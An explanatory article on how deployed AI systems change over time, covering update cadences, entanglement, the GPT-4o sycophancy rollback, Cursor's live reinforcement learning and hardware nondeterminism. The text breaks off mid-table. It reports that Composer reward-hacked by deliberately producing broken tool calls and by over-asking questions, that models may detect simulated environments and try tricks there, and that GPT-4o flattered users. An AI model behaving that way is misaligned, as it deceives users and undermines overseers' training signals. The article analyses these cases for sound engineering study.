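# Continual change in deployed AI systems and the risks of modifying them while they run

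## The layers of a deployed AI system and how fast each one changes

A deployed AI system is an AI model in service, together with the hardware, software and data that make it usable. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort insurance claims. Operators rarely stop changing these systems. They replace the model, rewrite its instructions, upgrade the software underneath it and move it to newer chips, mostly while people are using the system. These changes repair faults and close security holes, but they can also alter the system's behaviour in ways nobody intended. They also make earlier test results less useful, because a test only covers the system as it was when tested.

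Most of these systems today are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text as a string of tokens (word-pieces) and computes the probability of each possible next token. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. The behaviour that a user of a commercial service sees comes from chips, firmware, compilers, serving software, weights, prompts, data and tools working together, although in everyday talk people attribute it to the model alone ("GPT-5 got it wrong"). Together, these components make up the *deployed AI stack*. A *layer* is one part of the stack with its own versions and update schedule.

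### One request through the stack

An airline might run an assistant on its website using a language model that it buys access to from an AI company, the provider. A passenger types, "Can I move my flight to Friday for free?"

The question goes first to the *harness*, the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its history and runs its tools. The airline or its contractor wrote the harness and can change it at will. The harness combines the question with a system prompt (standing instructions, for example to discuss only flights), the earlier messages in the conversation and a list of tools, such as a link to the booking system. It also searches the airline's documents for passages about rebooking and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Engineers call this step retrieval and the passages retrieved data.

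The airline then sends the provider the assembled prompt and the name of the model it wants. The provider's router chooses the machines that will handle the request and, in some products, the model. The provider also runs a safety classifier, usually a smaller, separate model, which scores the text for forbidden content and can block it. A second classifier may check the answer before the provider returns it.

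A serving engine on the chosen machine holds the weights in memory and groups the passenger's question with other people's so that the chip stays busy. A compiler has already translated the model's mathematics into instructions for that type of chip. The chip carries them out with the help of a driver (the program through which the operating system controls the chip) and firmware (the program stored in the device itself). The result is a score for every token that could come next.

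Sampling code then uses the scores to choose a token. Suppose the only candidates are "Yes", with a score of 2, and "No", with a score of 1. The usual rule makes the probability of a token with score *z* proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. "Yes" has a probability of 73% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5. So with the same weights and prompt, about 27 passengers in a hundred would get "No" at the higher temperature and about 12 at the lower one. The engine adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next token until the answer is complete. If the answer contains a call to the booking system, the harness runs the call, puts the result into a new prompt and sends that prompt through the same process.

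A wrong answer to the passenger could therefore start almost anywhere, including in an outdated policy document, a careless edit to the system prompt, a new set of weights or a fault in the compiler. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about agents that operate browsers and files. The ability that people credit to such an agent, it argues, comes partly from its interfaces, permissions, memory and recovery mechanisms, so it can't be determined from the base model alone. The survey uses this claim to organise its material and doesn't test it, but the passenger's request shows why it is hard to deny.

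Control over the layers also depends on how a company gets the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may copy) and runs it on its own machines controls nearly everything down to the driver. A company that buys through a cloud platform may depend on two suppliers, the platform and the model's developer. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists retirement dates for its Claude models, Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own schedules for the versions of Claude they manage, so the same model can have a different end date depending on where a customer rents it.

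### The vocabulary of change

A *configuration* is the exact combination of layer versions and settings that serves a given request, and there are a great many of them. According to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), the open-source serving engine vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and more than 600 types of accelerator (chips that speed up AI computation). Each vLLM release goes out in eleven container images (ready-made packages of software) for different hardware and operating systems. Different settings also make different configurations, even when the model is the same. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is retiring gpt-5-pro, which it sold as a separate model in 2025, and recommends using gpt-6.1-sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro" instead.

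A *checkpoint* is a saved set of model weights that a provider can deploy. Training produces many checkpoints, and a provider normally serves one of them under one model name for months. But Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shipped new checkpoints of its coding model as often as every five hours.

A *regression* is a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. vLLM's version 0.20.0, released in May 2026, had two. It broke OpenAI's open model gpt-oss when operators split it across several Nvidia Blackwell chips, and it badly slowed DeepSeek V4 on another Nvidia system. The developers issued two emergency patches within days. Neither regression affected operators who didn't run those models on that hardware. Whether a change makes things worse typically depends on the configuration and on what users wanted from the system.

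Operators have standard ways to limit the damage from a bad change. In a *staged rollout*, they release a change to a small share of machines or users first (the canary group) and widen the release if measurements stay good. In a *rollback*, they return the system to the previous version after a change goes wrong. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

*Version pinning* is a customer's choice to stay on one fixed version of a model or component. Software teams also pin versions, and Luu describes a case that shows why. A vLLM test passed on Monday and crashed on Wednesday, and hours of reading the code changes in between didn't reveal the cause. The vLLM build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines, released that Wednesday. The team now locks the version of every package, including the packages that other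 packages need, and periodically updates the locked versions with a full test run each time. Even careful pinning therefore lets a team choose when a change happens, but rarely prevents it permanently.

### How often each layer changes

Suppliers publish schedules for some layers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists Nvidia's chip generations by year, and NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* explains how it releases drivers for its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). For firmware, the best account is *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* by Vashishtha (2026), who runs releases on a large fleet of AI machines. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured how quickly one leading model displaces another, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records additions to its programming interface (API).

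| Layer | Who decides | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip maker, then the data-centre operator | One Nvidia data-centre generation a year: Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027, Feynman in 2028 | Tom's Hardware, 2026 |
| Firmware | Data-centre operator | Each component on its own cadence; one combined release takes two weeks to cross a fleet | Vashishtha, November 2026 |
| GPU drivers | Nvidia, then the operator | New-feature branch about every quarter; production branch about every six months, with fixes for up to a year | NVIDIA, scheme in force since 2019 |
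| Serving engine (vLLM) | Open-source project, then the operator | Every two weeks since November 2025 | Luu, July 2026 |
| Provider's API | Provider | Three dated additions between 2 and 5 November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| System prompt and harness | Owner of the application | No common interval; the owner edits at will | None: each owner sets its own |
| Retrieved data | Owner of the documents | No common interval; whenever the owner updates the index | None: each owner sets its own |
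| Model releases | Provider | A new leader on Epoch's index about every seven weeks (median) | Epoch AI, July 2026 |
| Model retirements | Provider | About 12 to 14 months after release for the Claude models of 2025 with a retirement date; 16 months for GPT-5 | Anthropic, December 2026; OpenAI, November 2026 |

The seven-week figure depends on how Epoch AI counts changes of leader. Epoch combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest score at each date. GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 there were 17 leaders, none of which held the lead for 100 days. Epoch counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and acknowledges that some of these rises fall within the margin of error. Under a stricter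 rule, several of the leads would be longer.

The index also covers the whole industry, while a customer usually buys from one company, but the rate for a single company is close to the industry rate. According to Epoch's release dates, OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 through four intermediate versions, an average of about 52 days per step. Anthropic released eight Opus models between May 2025 and September 2026, or one every ten weeks.

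The rows can be added up to estimate the total rate of change. A provider that took every vLLM release, every production driver branch and every chip generation, and put a new model into service every seven weeks, would make 26 engine changes, two driver changes, one chip change and about seven model changes a year. Some part of the configuration would change every ten days on average, not counting firmware, prompts and data. No real operator adopts every update on this schedule, and many skip releases, but skipping a release only makes the next one larger. Luu describes having about 500 code changes to search through when a fortnightly release goes wrong. vLLM merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, and at that rate the number would be closer to 900.

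Prompts and retrieved data have no industry schedule because changing them costs almost nothing. If an airline rewrites its rebooking policy, its assistant will quote the new text as soon as it is indexed, without anyone retraining a model or restarting a machine. Prompts stored with a vendor do depend on that vendor's schedule. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the service that stored its customers' reusable prompts, and told customers to move them into their own application code. This probably improves record-keeping, since most companies already keep a history of every change to their code.

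When providers retire a model, they differ mainly in how much warning they give. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but notice for models with "preview" in their name can be as short as two weeks. It also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 and shut them down three months later, on 14 January 2027, which seems to fall short of the six-month minimum unless OpenAI counts them under one of the exceptions.

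Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It announced six rounds of retirements between December 2025 and November 2026, each with 60 to 62 days' notice, so it makes sense for customers to plan for the minimum. Earlier, users of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus received about six months' notice. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for most of its current models, one year after release.

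A customer who stays pinned to a model until it is retired makes one large jump instead of several small ones. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which skips at least GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. Customers who have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own examples) face the same deadline, because OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned version together with its base model.

### Why the pace is so high

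Competition explains much of this pace. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade fair in 2024 that his company had "a one-year rhythm", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera*, and the roadmap has kept to it since. Among model developers, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites Epoch's chart as evidence that rivals now catch up much faster, in smaller jumps. That reading of the chart seems right to me, though a composite score can't show which releases responded to a rival and which were simply ready.

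Cost also gives operators reason to replace chips and models. The vLLM project announced in the title of a November 2026 blog post that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system ran one DeepSeek model with 58 times the throughput of its predecessor. That is the project's own figure for one model at one output speed, and operators should not expect the same gain everywhere. Even a small fraction of it, though, would justify moving traffic to new chips. Keeping old models available also costs money, since each one occupies machines that a newer model could use. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, and it acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate, deprives researchers of models they were comparing, and carries risks for safety and for the welfare of the models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page instead cited reliability and an easier choice for developers as reasons for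 a batch of retirements in April 2026.

Other changes are repairs. The standard example is Meta's 2024 paper on training its Llama 3 models, whose figures Vashishtha repeats. Over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 466 interruptions to the job. Of these, 419 were unexpected, roughly one every three hours, and Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The individual parts were not especially unreliable, but with so many GPUs, even rare faults happen often. The rate works out to about one unexpected interruption per 2,060 GPU-days, so a single GPU would have run for more than five and a half years between them.

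Many of the fixes for such faults are new firmware or drivers, which help only the machines that have them installed. Vashishtha estimates that a job that fails every three hours loses about a sixth of its time to repeated work and restarts, which is a strong incentive to ship fixes quickly. The Llama 3 numbers come from training, where thousands of chips work in lockstep and one failure stops them all. A service that answers users runs many separate copies of a model, so a single fault does less harm, but the service uses the same kind of chips and needs the same kind of fixes.

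Security patches have recently become a much larger source of change. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed each month. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490, but the count rose to around 1,550 in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. The 21 organisations include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Red Hat and Linux, so some of these vulnerabilities are in software directly beneath AI models. Epoch thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, and that more people looking for bugs may explain some of the rest.

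By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects but knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. If maintainers fix even half of the rest, operators will have thousands more updates to install.

A system can also go out of date when nobody has touched it, because the world that it serves has changed. Let *x* stand for an input and *y* for the right response. The mix of cases that a system meets is P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*), and either factor can shift. *Data drift* is a change in P(*x*), in what people ask. *Concept drift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*), in what the right answer to the same question is. (Some writers use "concept drift" for both.)

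Suppose the airline's assistant answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly but only 70% of questions about a new route, which make up 10% of traffic. Overall accuracy is 88%. If the new route's share rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 82% even though no layer of the system has changed. This is called data drift. In concept drift, the correct answer itself changes, as when the airline starts charging for changes that used to be free. Adding fresh documents to the index may fix concept drift quickly, while data drift may require a better model. Agents that use other people's software face another form of drift because websites and tools change after the agent's release, which Chen and colleagues treat as a distinct maintenance problem.

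Finally, AI now writes much of the code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the figure doesn't measure how much more code there is or how much of it reaches the systems that serve customers. Still, we would expect more changes when each one takes less labour to write. AI also helps to undo changes. In the vLLM project, an automated analyst examines each night's test failures and proposes about 1.5 reversals a day for people to review. Luu reports that it identifies both the right failure and the change that caused it about 70% of the time.

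Providers have more choice about some of these causes than others. A provider could release models half as often and lose only its place in the market, but it could not safely install security patches half as often. Drift continues whether or not anyone releases anything.

### Changes that a customer can see and refuse

The airline in the example fully controls its harness, system prompt and documents, so it can inspect and reverse any change to them. It can also avoid newer model weights by choosing a dated model name, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 or gpt-5-2025-08-07, for as long as the provider keeps the old weights available. But OpenAI has also sold models under names that end in "latest", and a customer who uses one agrees to receive whatever version is newest.

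Customers can see when a model is retired, but they can't refuse the change. Requests to a Claude model fail after its retirement date. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity. A provider can withdraw a setting in the same way. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings in the API version dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes any of them now returns an error. Customers on an earlier API version can still use these settings with older models until those models retire.

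Customers see very little of what lies beneath the model name. A dated name identifies a set of weights, but the provider can replace the router, classifiers, serving engine, compiler, drivers, firmware or type of chip used to serve those weights without changing the name. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's retirement policy offers notice of such replacements. Operators make them routinely. A typical release by Vashishtha's team changes most of the firmware, drivers and supporting software on a machine at once, across tens of thousands of machines, while jobs keep running. These changes are not always harmless. Luu warns that a code change that works on one chip can shift a model's answers on another by enough to matter.

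A customer who wants to refuse these changes too has to run an open-weight model on its own hardware and lock the version of every component, as the vLLM project does with its packages. The customer is then responsible for every patch that a provider would have installed. Freezing the stack preserves its behaviour but also leaves known security holes open.

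## Why a change to one part alters behaviour elsewhere

An operator who installs a new driver or retrains a safety classifier usually means to change one thing, but in a system built on machine learning, other behaviour often changes too. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google drew on years of experience with live systems to explain why. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls the main cause *entanglement*, meaning that a learned component's behaviour depends on all its inputs and settings at once, so nobody can change one part in isolation. The paper sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to input data, training settings, sampling methods and nearly every other adjustment an engineer might make.

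The paper reports experience and contains no experiments, so it does not establish how far the slogan holds. The mechanism is easy to see in a model with two inputs.

### A model with two inputs

Suppose the airline trains a model to predict how many minutes a delayed passenger will spend on the phone to its call centre. The inputs are the length of the delay, *x*₁, and the length of the queue at the airport service desk, *x*₂. Both are in standard deviations from their average. Long delays produce long queues, so the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. The true relationship is

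minutes above average = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂.

Given enough data, ordinary least squares (which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error) will find the weights 3 and 2.

Now the airport stops sharing its queue data, and the airline retrains the model on delays alone. The weight on the delay rises to 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, although nobody changed the delay data, because the weight now also reflects the queue's effect. The forecasts stay reasonable as long as queues and delays keep rising together. But if the airport hires enough desk staff to keep the queue at its average length even during long delays, a passenger whose delay is two standard deviations above average will get a forecast of 9.2 minutes above average, when the right figure is 6.

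Rescaling an input is a subtler change. If the airport reports the queue in a different unit, ordinary least squares adjusts the queue's weight to compensate and leaves the delay's weight at 3. But many training methods add a penalty for large weights, and with these a change in the queue's unit can also change the delay's weight. With a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights, the fitted weights are 2.5 for the delay and 2.0 for the queue. If the queue figures are then divided by ten, retraining raises the delay's weight to about 3.8, because the smaller queue figures would need a very large weight to be useful, and the penalty discourages that.

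Even correcting an input can do damage if nobody retrains the model. Suppose a queue sensor has always reported half the true value, and the model has learned a weight of 4 instead of 2 to compensate. When the manufacturer repairs the sensor, the queue has twice the effect it should on the model's output. Sculley and colleagues warn about this kind of silent fix to an input.

### Why an interface doesn't contain the change

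Ordinary software also has dependencies, which programmers call coupling. They control it with interfaces, which specify what a component accepts and returns. A programmer can replace the code that sorts the airline's flights by price with a faster method without affecting the rest of the program, because every correct method returns the same list. A change that breaks the interface, such as returning prices in cents instead of euros, can still cause problems, but tools can trace which code calls which. Sculley and colleagues point out that far fewer tools can trace data dependencies.

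An interface to a learned model fixes only the form of the output. A classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 has the same interface before and after retraining, even if every score has changed. Suppose the airline blocks any message that scores above 0.8, a threshold someone chose by hand for the old version. A new version could be better at telling abuse from complaints but give higher scores overall, and the airline would start blocking ordinary passengers. A stricter interface would have to specify the right score for every message, and engineers use machine learning because they can't write that specification.

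Improving one model can make the models that depend on it less accurate, even after they are retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a system of the kind used in self-driving cars, where one model estimates depth from a pair of cameras and other models use its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers swapped in a depth model with a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors on its output. Average precision, a detection score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one car detector and from 34.42 to 27.64 for a pedestrian detector of the same design. It barely changed for a pedestrian detector of another design.

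The new depth model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The drop of about one point for cars is small, but the pedestrian result is hard to dismiss. Wu and colleagues found a likely cause: the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, but the detector had also trained on distant ones, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. The engineers could repair the damage once they understood the dependency, but the depth model's own test did not reveal it.

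### Dependencies that nobody designed

Some dependencies between models form after the models are deployed. A *correction cascade* starts when a team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and trains a second model to correct the first one's output. For example, the airline might predict refund claims on its Asian routes by correcting a model built for Europe. If the European model's predictions are always 10% too low, the second model learns to make up the difference, so fixing the European model later makes the Asian forecasts too high. Once several corrections are stacked, improving any single model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend training the original model to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model.

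An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owner. The airline's marketing department might find the call-length forecasts in a log file and use them to decide who gets a voucher. When the call centre retrains its model, different passengers get vouchers, and neither team knows why. Access controls can prevent this inside a company. A company that sells access to a language model has much less protection, because its customers' programs may rely on the wording or length of an answer without the provider knowing.

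A *feedback loop* arises when a model's output affects its own later inputs. In a direct loop, the model influences its own future training data. In a *hidden feedback loop*, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving either system changes what people click on, and those clicks then change the other system. The two systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one firm's trading model can move the prices that another firm's model learns from.

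### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sculley and colleagues wrote about systems much simpler than a chatbot. The best-known recent case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because of its *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

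OpenAI updates a model like this partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the result. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it before launch.

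The April update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user approval scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. A change that lowers this weight to 80% leaves the frank reply ahead, by 0.72 to 0.58. Three such changes, each harmless when tested alone, lower it to 60%, and the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The changes don't have to interact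 in any complicated way. Each one reduces the frank reply's lead, and a test that only checks which reply wins won't detect the loss until the lead is gone.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launching it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but by OpenAI's account nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the good test results against a few people's impressions and launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it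 later called wrong.

The New York Times published a more critical account, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises. According to the Times, the winning candidate, called "HH" internally, did well in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone called it sycophantic, but management approved it anyway for the sake of engagement. In both accounts, the warning came from people while the metrics were favourable, though the accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

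The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer explanation a few days later, it blamed several changes but gave no measurement for any of them. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to remove the changes one at a time, retrain, and publish how sycophantic each version was.

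Later research at Meta gives some support to the broader explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly, whereas they should usually prefer it if human feedback generally teaches flattery. In one dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, and in another the difference almost vanished. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate, but it was sometimes strong where the user was wrong. On mistaken moral claims, for example, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured agreeable answers by 23 percentage points.

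Personal information had a clearer effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta result makes it more likely that memory contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy, though ChatGPT doesn't necessarily present memories the way the experiment did. Meta also didn't study ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, which may well be more biased towards flattery than the public datasets.

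### Cursor's model, retrained on its users

The new reward signal in GPT-4o was one turn of a feedback loop: people rated the answers, and OpenAI trained on the ratings. Cursor runs a much faster loop on Composer, its coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle, which takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to programmers, and code in the editor records how they respond, for example whether they keep an edit.
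2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint, and the loop starts again.

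The cycle is short because reinforcement learning works best on data from the model it is training, and after a week of updates the recorded interactions would come from an older model. Jackson and colleagues say that stale data would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. All three improvements were modest. The company was reporting on its own product and gave no baseline rates or margins of error, so the results are better evidence that the loop can work than of how well it works.

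The loop also produced two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a better reward without doing what its designers wanted. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began to produce broken calls deliberately, as Jackson and colleagues put it, and so avoided the negative reward. Training had made ordinary failures less likely but had not penalised broken calls, so the share of broken calls could grow. A rule for cleaning training data had therefore changed how the model behaved for users. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

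The other hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking more questions a bad choice. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

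Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every connection between data collection, reward and deployment is a possible target. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be no other signal to show that the score is wrong. Real programmers are trying to get work done and will object when the model doesn't help, so each hack in effect produces a bug report. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, gives another argument for real use, which is that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then try out tricks for a better reward.

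This reply is convincing for code, up to a point. Composer gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer can usually see by then whether the code works. But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, and both hacks exploited places where it didn't. Live use exposes cheating that users can notice, provided that somebody records their objections. With the broken tool calls, the pipeline was discarding the examples in which users had got nothing useful. The GPT-4o testers were also real users, and they liked the model. Someone who receives flattering advice may not discover that it was bad for months, if ever.

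### How far everything changes everything

Taken literally, the slogan is false. If delays and queues had been uncorrelated in the call-length model, removing the queue would have left the delay's weight at exactly 3. Changing the unit also left it at 3 when there was no penalty on the weights. The slogan is close to true for a large language model, because almost any update to the weights will move almost every output probability by a tiny amount, but it gives an engineer very little information.

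To be useful, the claim that a change to one part alters behaviour elsewhere has to name a behaviour, a way of measuring it and a tolerance. An engineer can then test whether a change moves the measurement by more than the tolerance. The engineer can also compare the effect of making two changes together with the sum of their separate effects. If they match, the effects are additive, and testing each change separately is enough to predict the combined result on that measure. Any difference is an interaction.

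*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports this kind of test on the harness. It covers all 32 combinations of five common agent components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection), using a small Llama model on a question-answering benchmark. A formula that gave each component the same effect in every combination explained about 92% of the variation in scores. Adding terms for every pair of components made the formula worse at predicting combinations it hadn't been fitted to. On this evidence, a component's effect on the average score mostly doesn't depend on which others are present.

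Tools had such a large effect in this experiment that they account for much of the good fit, but the remaining variation can still matter to an operator. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger Llama model's score by 0.072. An operator who upgraded the model could therefore find that a component it had rightly left out would now help. Liu ran the larger model only once per configuration, so the exact reversal may be partly due to chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations he tried scored almost the same, which suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to the components around them.

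*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more interference. An AI system rewrote a coding agent's harness over ten rounds, raising the success rate on 89 tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then tested parts of the new harness individually in the old one. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the model's actions) add up to 11.1 points, compared with 7.3 for the complete harness. Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts don't simply add up, but their sum leaves out the new system prompt, which lowered the score by 2.3 points when tested alone. Including it brings the sum to 8.8 points and reduces the gap to 1.5 points, or little more than one task.

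Some gaps are larger than the average, though. On the 55 tasks of medium difficulty, adding up the separate effects predicts a success rate of about 96%, but the complete harness reached 88%. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since two components can't both get credit for solving the same task.

Results on individual tasks change more than averages do. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 automatically improved harnesses with the originals, giving each version eight attempts at every task. Every improved harness solved some tasks that its original had never solved, but failed all eight attempts at others that its original had solved at least once. In one case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though the new version never solved ten tasks that the original had.

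Chance produces some of the same pattern. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If a researcher tests the same unchanged agent twice, with eight attempts each time, there is about a 25% chance that the task will count as solved the first time and lost the second. The finding that every harness lost something is therefore weaker support for the slogan than it seems, although the larger swings in individual cases still need an explanation.

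Engineers have several ways to limit how far a change spreads. Lin and colleagues kept each type of component in separate files, so that they could trace an edit and reverse it without touching the others. A team can also pin its input data, as Sculley and colleagues suggest, though the system then runs on older data. Other designs stop a faulty component from disrupting those around it. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 production incidents, tested a combination of isolated components, checks on what passes between them and automatic cut-offs for failing parts. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults, this combination reduced the average recovery time by 71%. Such barriers work best against outright failures, and many of them would miss a reply that is well formed but slightly more flattering than yesterday's.

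Ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, offer weaker protection than they seem to. Suppose three models vote on ten questions. Each gets two wrong, but no two models miss the same question, so the majority is right every time. An engineer then replaces one of them with a better model that misses only one question, which another model also misses. The majority is now wrong on that question, so the ensemble's score drops from ten to nine even though one of its members improved. Sculley and colleagues make the general point that an ensemble depends on its members making different mistakes, and that nobody can preserve this by testing them one at a time.

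Keeping updates small limits the effect of each one, as long as behaviour changes smoothly with the size of the update, but small changes can add up. In the invented GPT-4o example, every step reduced the frank reply's lead by the same 0.08, and only the third changed the answer users would see. Cursor's edit rate could likewise have drifted down over many checkpoints, each only slightly different from the one before. Small updates therefore control the spread to other behaviour only if someone also compares the current version with a much earlier one.

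Even where the effects are mostly additive, people and models are bad at predicting where the harm will appear. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the AI system that edited the harness had to list in advance which tasks each round of edits would fix and which it might break. It predicted about half of the fixes but only 11% of the regressions, and random guessing would have caught roughly half as many regressions.

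## Why the same model can behave differently on different hardware and software

A model's answers can change even when its weights, prompt and harness stay the same, for example when the provider moves it to another type of chip, upgrades the serving engine or receives more traffic. The usual cause is harmless differences in rounding, but sometimes a compiler or chip is producing wrong results. A user who sees only the answers can't easily tell which is the cause.

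### Rounding

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because the computer rounds after every step, the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

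A computer can get different results for 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ depending on the order of operations. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, rounding removes the 0.1 and the result is 0. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is 0.1.

The effect of rounding depends on the number format. Language models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant digits. The fp16 format is more precise but covers a narrower range, and fp32 uses twice as many bits. The table shows how each format stores two nearby scores.

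| Format | Bits for the digits | Step size between 16 and 32 | 20.03 becomes | 20.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 23 | about 0.000002 | 20.03 | 20.05 |
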